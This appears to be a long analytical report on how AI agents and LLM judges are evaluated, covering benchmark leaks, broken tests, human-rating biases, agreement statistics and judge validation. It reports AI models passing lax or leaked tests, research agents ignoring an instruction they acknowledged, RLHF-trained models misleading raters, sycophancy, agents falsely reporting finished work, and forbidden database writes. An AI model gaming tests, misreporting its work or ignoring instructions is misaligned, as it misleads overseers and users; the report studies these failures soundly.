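The February audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, which also supply much of the text used to train models. To look for leaks, the auditors had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced a new rule for validating usernames, along with its line numbers in the file, when given only the task's identifier.

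Leaks and faulty tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from a later release of the software. Such a test rejects correct solutions that lack the parameter, so it favours models that have memorised the official solution. The audit does not establish how much the leaks raised scores, but OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, and stopped reporting scores.

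Leaked solutions are a weaker argument for human scoring than faulty tests are. A maintainer who reviews a fix the model memorized will probably accept it, because the project itself adopted that fix. The remedy is to use new tasks that no model has seen, whether people or machines score the work.

### The replacement benchmark

The February audit recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then found that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

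An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated them by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken. Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that require unstated details, but some tests were too lax and would accept an incomplete solution. The engineers and agents differed most on lax tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents' review.

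These numbers are a reason to doubt the high scores as well as the low ones. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. It may have benefited from lax tests or guessed what the hidden tests checked for. Either way, those passes are poor evidence that it can do the work.

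The audit has evidence for both sides. Agents did much of the work, and the engineers judged that 87% of the tasks the filter flagged were broken. OpenAI expects such faults to become easier to find as models improve. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, so nobody knows how many faults the filter missed, and the agents tended to overlook the faults that let bad work through.

### Work that has no quick check

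Even with these faults, software is a favourable case for proxies, because automatic tests can check a large part of what matters. Much less of what matters in research can be checked this way. A program can confirm that an experiment ran and that the code reproduces the reported numbers, but not that the experiment was worth running or that the conclusion follows from the results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work of this kind, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and each trait controlled by altering the model's internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become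 less accurate because the data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the result.

The agents mostly did well on everything a program could easily check. They repaired faults in their computing setup, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. The literature search impressed the reviewers, who also thought the opening ideas resembled their own. But they rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personality traits a 2 ("Reject") and the paper on changing data a 1 ("Strong Reject"). The first reviewer objected that the agent seemed to have picked its main traits by hand. The second said the agent had made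 "a huge leap" by trying a few signals from inside the model, finding that none worked, and concluding that no such signal could.

Throughout, the agents had access to an automatic judge, a separate copy of the model that was given only the finished paper and the conference's review form and told to review the paper as a qualified referee would. Over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict, "Weak Reject", was milder than either expert's. Like the experts, it described the traits as hand-picked, and it noted that testing six signals does not show that none can work. But it listed these points alongside many minor ones, as if they all mattered about equally. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the experts' criticisms called for a new approach. An outside reviewing tool was milder still and recommended acceptance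 for early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

The judge's leniency of one or two grades mattered here even when it reached the right decision, because the agents used its verdicts to decide what to do next. A "Weak Reject" suggests that a paper needs more work, and a "Strong Reject" suggests starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think that better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change course.

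Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged a different approach harshly. Conference reviewers also often disagree with each other. However, both reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and their main complaints were about evidence and reasoning more than taste. Repeating the second question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software produced most of the same failures.

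When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Choosing what to measure is the first step in building a proxy, so this weakness matters for anyone who wants a model to design the evaluation as well as do the scoring.

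In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a wider set of METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Two of the tasks called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

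The argument task directly tests models as judges in a subject where nobody can look up the answer. METR had used a similar task in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on LMCA, which Anthropic describes as a collection of arguments that experts have rated. Anthropic says that models are typically worse at tasks where neither experiment nor mathematics can settle the answer. Training is a likely reason, because developers improve models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a program can detect it. If so, models will tend to be strongest on the tasks that proxies measure best, and a set of tasks chosen because they are easy to score will overstate what models can do on other tasks.

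Newsroom America also reports progress on the evaluation-design task. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Since no design was found to be useful, the bar is presumably lower than being of real use to the staff. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is a practical drawback of the human standard, because without scores that are easy to produce and repeat, it takes much longer to find out how fast models are improving.

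### Better instructions and stricter rubrics

Supporters of automatic scoring can reply that many of these gaps come from how people set up the agents and the judges. Agents can't follow conventions that nobody told them about, and a judge can't apply a standard missing from its instructions.

For code, the reply is strong, and the maintainer studies support part of it. METR considers it likely that better prompting would resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. The earlier study suggested instructions written for the particular project, with good examples. Someone could write down most of a project's conventions, and including them in the instructions would raise *r*, the share of passing work that is also usable. The tests would still not measure *r*, so a developer who changed the instructions would need maintainers to review another sample to find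 out whether *r* had risen.

The research agents' behaviour is a reason not to expect too much from instructions over a long task. After trial runs in which the agents settled on an approach too early, Kirgis and colleagues told them to spend a minimum time exploring. The agents acknowledged the rule and later ignored it. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit. A few lines of code can enforce a page limit, but nobody has a comparable check for whether an agent gave up on a good idea too soon.

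A stricter rubric would change the judge instead of the agent. This again looks promising for code quality, because the maintainers left written reasons for their decisions, and a developer could turn the common ones into criteria for an LLM judge. METR raised this possibility in the earlier study, noting that the gap between tests and full review would matter less if LLM judges could assess the more subjective requirements well. In the research case studies, too, the automatic reviewer found many of the right faults. Its verdicts might have been closer to the experts' if the rubric had required it to reject papers for unsupported conclusions or hand-picked data.

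Strictness alone proves little, though, because it is easy to achieve. Lowering all the reviewer's verdicts by a grade or two would have matched the experts on both papers, and so would rejecting every paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their automatic reviewers recognised poor work or rejected whatever they saw, because both papers were poor. To find out, someone would have to give the same reviewer papers that experts had accepted.

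## The case that human ratings are also a proxy

A third view is that human ratings are also measurements with errors, including verdicts like the reviewers' rejections, which the argument for human judgement takes as the standard. A rater sees only some of the evidence, studies it for a limited time and answers a particular question about it. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their own projects had already adopted. An automatic judge that matches raters perfectly also repeats any mistakes they make.

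Human raters sometimes agree with each other very little. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of service conversations and chose the one the customer would find more satisfying, or called a tie. They made the same choice 47.4% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.19. They agreed with two LLM judges more often, 59.0% of the time on average. Adding raters reduces this noise, but not a bias that most raters share.

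### What raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) looked for such biases in ratings of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

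The researchers then told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully annotated 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive text. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers found more. The researchers had a hypothesis to test, so their annotations aren't neutral either.

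If raters trust confident text, a model trained on their ratings might become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on an automatic imitation of human ratings. The raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of several thousand words, or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but raters approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. In two versions of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from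 46.7% to 70.2%.

A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and the reward model, which scored the answers during training, never received the passage. Training could therefore still make the model's answers more convincing, but could hardly teach it to answer correctly. When the critics repaired one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

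The critics object to the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, though they still consider the general risk plausible. They did not repeat the human ratings, and their critique does not undermine the separate finding that, even before the training, raters with three minutes accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers.

Raters also reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated responses that took their side about 9% higher in quality than responses that didn't. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable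 version.

About 400 people then used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less satisfying and less respectful than the other three. The quality of the finished emails, as graded by an LLM, did not differ significantly. However, people rated the most agreeable version no higher than the one without special instructions. The tasks also gave people little chance to benefit from accuracy, since policy opinions can't be checked against a correct answer.

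### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Those studies mostly concern text that a careful reader could check. The result of a customer-service agent's work is in a database, so a customer can't check it by reading the conversation. In the Amazon study, Bodhwani and colleagues measured how much this affects ratings of such agents.

Three people from outside the project rated 150 of the study's conversations, reading only what a customer would see. Their ratings were consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). LLM judges built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reproduced the panel's satisfaction ratings with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, where the raters' own consistency set a ceiling of 0.85. A developer who tested the judges only against these ratings would have approved both.

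But satisfaction was unrelated to success. Of the 40 conversations that the panel rated 5 or more out of 7 for satisfaction, 23 (57.5%) had failed, about the same proportion as in the whole sample. The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, and 56% to 64% of the conversations rated highly on each had failed. The five ratings were so closely correlated that they amount to one general impression.

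In one example, a customer, Yusuf Rossi, asks to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple one. The agent confirms his identity, lists the options and reports that "both modifications" are complete, but it left one of the pending orders unchanged. The panel gave the conversation an average of 5.5. The shopper judge gave it 7, and so did the supervisor judge, even though it could see the agent's tool calls.

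The ratings of the four deliberately degraded agents show that people could detect a fault when it was visible in the conversation. Three of the agents had tight limits on output length, which could cut off a message partway through. The panel gave them averages of 2.7 to 3.1, below every working version. The fourth had a limit of six steps, so it broke off before it could change anything, but each message still read as helpful. Its average was 4.6, and only one of the twelve versions scored higher.

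This makes the lack of an overall relationship more surprising. The visibly broken versions nearly always failed and got low ratings, which should have produced a positive correlation between satisfaction and success. The correlation was instead slightly negative (−0.15), so the panel probably rated failures above successes among the working versions. One likely reason is that customers are disappointed by a correct refusal but happy when an agent breaks the policy to help them.

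The supervisor judge would score a successful conversation higher than a failed one about 73% of the time, for pairs drawn from the main set of about 3,700 conversations. The figure was 49% for the shopper judge and 44% for the human panel on its own sample. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence determines how reliable an evaluator is. Their design can't establish that, because the two judges also had different instructions. No person got the supervisor's evidence and instructions, so the study also doesn't compare people with LLM judges at the same job.

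The human panel also judged a harder set of conversations. On what appears to be the panel's own sample, the supervisor judge accepted 63 conversations, of which 30 (47.6%) had failed. That is lower than the panel's 57.5%, but the judge's advantage is much smaller than the figures for the main set suggest.

### How far the result reaches

The biggest limitation is that the panel was told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and was warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The ratings therefore show that a pleasant experience is poor evidence of success, but not that people would fail to recognise success if asked to look for it.

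The sample was also narrow. All 150 conversations seem to come from the twelve versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a third of which were deliberately broken. Only 40 conversations were satisfying, so the true failure rate could be from about 42% to 73% based on sampling error alone.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.4 playing the customer. Of the conversations that satisfied the shopper judge, 69.8% had failed, which they present as confirmation. But this customer was harder to serve, and 79% of all the conversations had failed. With the original simulated customer on the same tasks, 52.9% of the satisfying conversations and 68% of all conversations had failed. With both customers, the conversations that satisfied the judge failed less often than average, so the judge's ratings did carry some information about failure.

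People rating maths tutoring sessions also missed errors. Of 31 sessions rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 ended with a wrong answer. In one session, the problem was to count the passes when eleven players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The correct answer is 330, but the tutor congratulated the student on answering 165, and the session was rated 10 out of 10. Without knowing how often lower-rated sessions ended with a wrong answer, we can't tell whether such ratings are uninformative or merely imperfect.

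A study with real people as customers comes closer to testing whether they can recognise success. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Afterwards, each person answered a direct question about whether the agent had completed the task. Their answers had almost no relation to the result of the official database check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and in about 67% of those that passed.

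When customer ratings and the database check disagree, Zhou, Sun and colleagues blame the check, which can reject a valid solution and can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. The Amazon researchers treat the check as correct and the ratings as misleading. Both explanations fit the numbers, since the customers couldn't see the database and the check has known faults. Experts would have to examine the full records of the disputed conversations to find out how often the ratings and the check were each wrong.

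The real customers also behaved differently from simulated ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. The agent passed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

A customer's temperament affects ratings too. In the Amazon study, agents succeeded as often with anxious customers as with skeptical ones, but the shopper judge's satisfaction scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. Two agents serving different kinds of customers could therefore get different ratings for equally good work.

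### Ranking agents without measuring success

Even the shopper judge ranked about 90% of clearly unequal pairs of agents correctly, although its scores didn't separate their successful conversations from their failed ones. The more successful agents were apparently also more pleasant to deal with.

The supervisor judge's ranking was much closer to the ranking by task success, but it still preferred the worse agent in 27 of 87 closely matched pairs (31%). The 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from 12% to 50%, and 50% is the rate expected from random guessing. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the benchmark, because each agent's success rate has a standard error of about 3 to 6 percentage points. If two agents are only 5 points apart, the benchmark can easily get their order wrong.

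Bodhwani and colleagues tried to improve the judge, with little success. Averaging four judges again produced 27 wrong pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Using human ratings to correct for customer type raised the judge's correlation with task success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the correction. The correlation fell to 0.68 on customer types left out of the fitting, slightly worse than the original judge's. Leaving the closest pairs unranked cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the 87 pairs without a verdict.

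An LLM judge can also favour the model it is built on, or that model's relatives. Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the difference was 0.75 points larger (out of 7) for Claude agents than for others. The researchers call this self-preference, though some of it could come from GPT-5.5 scoring Claude agents too low. It did not decide the ranking, since both judges put the same three GPT agents at the top, although two of them ranked only seventh and ninth by task success. But a 0.75-point difference could easily change whether an agent reaches a fixed pass mark.

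A judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted score for the same answer and counts only the excess as bias. On difficult questions, a judge that can't solve the problem may accept a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore also tests whether the judge favours its own wrong answers more than those of an equally capable model.

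*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outsiders did. The usual precaution of hiding which model wrote each answer did little here, since revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. Excluding a judge's own answers may not be enough either, because earlier studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour related or similar models.

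Human raters have no such ties to a model, which is a good reason to include them when the judge and an agent come from the same company, but they can still misjudge what the agent did.

### Experts with time and the full record

Defenders of human judgement can accept most of these findings but reply that they concern quick ratings by people who saw only part of the evidence, not judgements by experts with time, tools and the full record. The critics themselves rely on this distinction. Hosking and colleagues measured the crowdworkers' errors against their own careful annotations, and Wen and colleagues say that the true standard usually comes from experts without a time limit.

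In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two specialists reviewed desktop-computer tasks that an agent had failed according to the test scripts. One found 37 that had actually succeeded and the other 35, with 34 in common. Often, the script accepted only one solution. *OSReward* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which several LLM judges accepted a run because its record read like a completed task, although the human label was failure. In another case in the paper, the agent's own account hid the fact that a required command never appeared in the terminal, much as Dana's agent reported a referral it never made.

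OpenAI had a warning before it released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, even though tests with a small number of users seemed to show that they liked it.

Expertise and time help, but they don't guarantee a correct verdict. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In one condition, the code passed the automatic checks despite a hidden fault. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it and question the agent. They still failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 attempts, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

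Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. This fits the argument for giving experts more time, but they probably spent some of the extra minutes repairing a fault they had already found.

A fuller or clearer record of an agent's actions may not by itself help people judge the agent more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked the detailed record missed small errors with serious effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

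The reviewer also has to judge the evidence against the right goal. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) includes tasks in which a simulated user asked an agent only to prepare a draft, or to wait for approval before changing a website. In 62% of these cases, the user considered the task done when the agent delivered its work. After the users checked the site and found it unchanged, their satisfaction averaged 1.86 out of 5, although the agent was right to stop. An expert who knows only the original goal could make the same mistake.

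For some qualities, however, the evaluation is meant to measure a person's response. If a customer finds an agent disrespectful, a database cannot show that the customer is wrong. The same is partly true of clarity, which depends on whether readers can follow the explanation. Members of the intended audience are therefore better raters of clarity than experts, who may understand a poor explanation because they already know the subject.

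Even for clarity, though, a rating can miss a problem that a direct test would find. Dana might truthfully say that her agent explained everything clearly, but if someone asked her what would happen next, she would say that the refunds team was going to write to her within a week.

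## What agreement with human judges shows

People usually defend an LLM judge by reporting how often it gave the same verdict as a person, such as on 85% or 90% of outputs. This agreement rate can be high for reasons unrelated to the judge's skill. Chance is the easiest of these to correct for.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when most outputs pass. Suppose a person and an automatic judge each pass 85% of an agent's outputs. If the judge chose which outputs to pass at random, both would pass an output 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, so they would agree on 74.5% of outputs.

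Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get beyond that level:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes an output. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the person and the judge agree on 80% of outputs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

The judge's 80% agreement with the person is poor. Out of 100 outputs, both passed 75, both failed 5 and they disagreed on 20. The person failed 15 outputs, and the judge caught only five of them. A judge that passed everything would agree with the person on 85%, five points more, but it would catch no failures and its kappa would be zero.

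A judge with a good overall kappa can still agree less with humans on some verdicts or criteria. *ShellBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday requests, such as writing a note or editing a file. Annotators graded 290 of its judge's decisions without seeing the verdicts, and 278 of these ended up with an agreed human label. The judge matched 89.9% of those labels, with a kappa of 0.75. The annotators agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, raw agreement was also 90%, but the annotators agreed with only 10 of the judge's 17 fails, and the judge passed three of the 13 outputs that the annotators failed. Kappa for the safety criteria alone works out at about 0.61.

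### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa. They used 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgements. The judges compared pairs of text answers, not agents' transcripts. Zheng and colleagues had first reported that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time on MT-Bench. On the same benchmark, the judges' raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, while their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. With kappa multiplied by 100, each judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement.

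Chance agreement explains only part of this drop, although the paper gives it as the reason. The paper takes chance agreement to be about a third because there are three possible verdicts (either answer, or a tie). At that rate, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77, not the reported 0.48. Ties probably explain the rest, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them.

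The original MT-Bench results fit this explanation. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with people corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, and people's agreement with each other corresponds to about 0.45. So the modest kappas on MT-Bench partly reflect people's own disagreement about which of two chatbot answers is better, and a judge that scores 0.48 there may be doing about as well as a person.

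A judge can match people's preferences well and still be bad at telling a right answer from a wrong one. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled by which answer is correct instead of which one people like, the same judges' kappas varied much more, from 0.27 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.49 on MT-Bench to 0.88, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.47 to 0.28 and dropped from fifth place to twentieth.

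Norman and colleagues also showed judges the same pairs several times and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge they tested, scoring 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It was also the most biased by order. Across pairs shown in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less biased, with a repeatability of 0.988, but still chose one position 62.5% of the time.

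These results are compatible because repeating a measurement reveals only its random error. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would not depend on quality. On JudgeBench, MiniMax M2.7 was less repeatable than Qwen 3 8B (0.878 against 0.979), but its kappa was higher (0.72 against 0.29). Running MiniMax several times and taking the majority verdict could reduce its random error, but the same method would not reduce Qwen's bias.

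The high repeatability comes partly from the researchers running every model at temperature zero, which makes its output least random. They also suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for judges that reason before they answer. They recommend swapping the order of the answers, repeating each judgement at least three times, and validating on both a preference benchmark and a correctness benchmark. This advice doesn't depend on the particular models they tested.

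### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

The judge shows the same combination of repeatability and bias when it scores agents. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail sections of τ²-bench. A judge built on GPT-4.1-mini read each transcript and its tool calls twice, without the policy document. Its two verdicts matched each other 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

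The judge was consistent largely because it was lenient. It failed only 95 conversations in all, and passed 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. Two runs of such a lenient judge would agree about 90% of the time by chance. The judge's kappa with the benchmark is about 0.07, barely above the 0 expected from a judge that ignored the transcripts.

Some of that disagreement could come from errors in the benchmark. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which has expert labels for over 1,300 runs by web-browsing agents, found that rule-based checks tend to reject many valid runs. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 of the conversations by hand without seeing the automatic scores. The sample overrepresented some kinds of disagreement, so Im weighted the results to represent the full set. The benchmark matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 82% of the time,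 and the judge matched them 58% of the time. The judge wrongly passed 40% of all conversations and wrongly failed 2%.

Its most serious misses were forbidden writes, in which an agent changed the database although the policy required it to refuse. For example, an agent cancelled a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The labelled sample contained 11 such cases, and the judge passed all of them. Im then tried stronger models, gave the judges the full transcript in place of a shortened one, and ran each with and without the policy:

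| Scorer | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The policy document hardly affected the weaker judges but made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter. GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. All three judges come from one company and used much the same prompt, so a judge from another company or with better instructions might do better.

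The simple rule in the last row uses no language model. It fails a conversation if the task called for a change to the database and none occurred, or if the task called for no change and one occurred. The rule caught all 11 forbidden writes, but this is weak evidence in its favor because Im's definition of a forbidden write includes a change that the task did not call for, which is what the rule checks. The annotators found a wrong decision about changing the database in 53 conversations, and the rule caught 24 of them. In most of the others, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule would also pass Dana's conversation, where no change was due and none occurred.

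Even so, the rule matched the human labels on task success 77% of the time and the best judge 74%, a difference well within sampling error. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because someone had to specify in advance whether each task called for a change. But for a developer who can supply that information, the rule is a simple way to catch a kind of failure that most of these judges missed.

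Im's labels also show that kappa can fall when raw agreement rises. When the two annotators first marked whether each agent had followed the policy, they agreed on 65.0% of conversations, for a kappa of 0.317. They then met to clarify the criterion and marked everything again. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell to 0.306. Both annotators now passed more conversations, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to about 63%. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.32 to 0.60 on the same labels. Because the choice of statistic can reverse the conclusion, researchers should publish the full table of both annotators' pass and fail marks so that readers can calculate any of these figures.

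The annotators disagreed so much that the policy labels are a weak standard for evaluating any judge. None of the automatic scorers matched the labels better than a rule that marks every conversation as compliant, which would match them 69% of the time.

### Harder tasks and panels of judges

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) varied the difficulty of its tasks. Each of the 3,808 tasks asks a model to plan a sequence of tool calls for a business request. The researchers wrote three versions of every request, each meant to be vaguer than the last, but all with the same correct plan. Six judges marked the plans of five models on four points, such as whether the model had chosen the right tools and put them in the right order. A program that had the correct plan supplied the reference marks. In a check of 120 hard tasks, the program agreed with a human annotator on 92.7% of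 marks.

All the judges agreed less with the reference as the tasks got harder. The drop was about one and a half times as steep when the judges could not see the correct plan, as is normal once an agent is in use. On the hard versions without the plan, the paper reports agreement of 77% to 82% across all six judges, which ranged from a small open model to GPT-5.4.

The judges' accuracy depended more on which model had written the plans. It was 69% to 73% for SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, and 83% to 85% for Llama 3.3 70B. The judges' instructions probably contributed to this gap, because they told a judge without the plan to start from full marks. A judge that gave everything full marks would match the reference more closely on better plans, and so would look more accurate. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks, accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points on plans from the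 two weakest models and by at most 1 point on those from the other three. They conclude that for capable models, the difficulty of the tasks is the main limit on the judges' accuracy.

Combining judges did not help. On the hard tasks without the plan, the panel of six scored 79.5% and the best single judge 79.8%. A panel cancels errors only if its members make different ones, and these judges tended to fail on the same tasks. Across all the tasks, they agreed more when they had less information, giving identical marks 92.6% of the time without the plan and 79.1% with it. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that their verdict is right.

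### The alternative annotator test

Neither raw agreement nor kappa has a natural pass mark, since people also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. Their test asks whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 outputs. Suppose three experts, one of them called Ana, have each passed or failed the same 100 transcripts. The test then works like this:

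1. Leave Ana out and treat the other two experts as the standard.
2. For each transcript, find the share of those two experts that Ana agrees with and the share that the judge agrees with. Whoever has the larger share did better, and equal shares are a tie.
3. Count the results, crediting ties to both sides. If they tie on 70 transcripts, the judge does better on 12 and Ana on 18, then the judge did at least as well on 82% and Ana on 88%.
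4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from Ana's figure, because the judge is cheaper. The researchers used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With 0.2, Ana's 88% becomes 68%.
5. Use a paired *t*-test to find out whether the judge's 82% exceeds 68% by more than chance would explain. Here it does (*p* is about 0.006), so the judge wins against Ana.
6. Do the same for the other two experts, correct for having run several tests, and count the wins. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

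In this example, the judge won even though Ana represented her colleagues better than it did. With an allowance of 0.1, it would not have won (*p* is about 0.23). Passing therefore means that the judge is not much worse than a typical annotator, and the allowance, ε, sets how much worse it may be. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, so the judge may fall furthest short of the annotators who are likely to know the most.

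Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, with mixed results. With only basic instructions, no model passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o gave the majority verdict on 68% of the pairs. The failures may be due to a shortage of data, since MT-Bench has about two annotators per pair and the test used only 120 pairs. Results also varied within a dataset. When rating photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but did poorly on shape. A developer whose rubric has several criteria should therefore test the model on each one separately.

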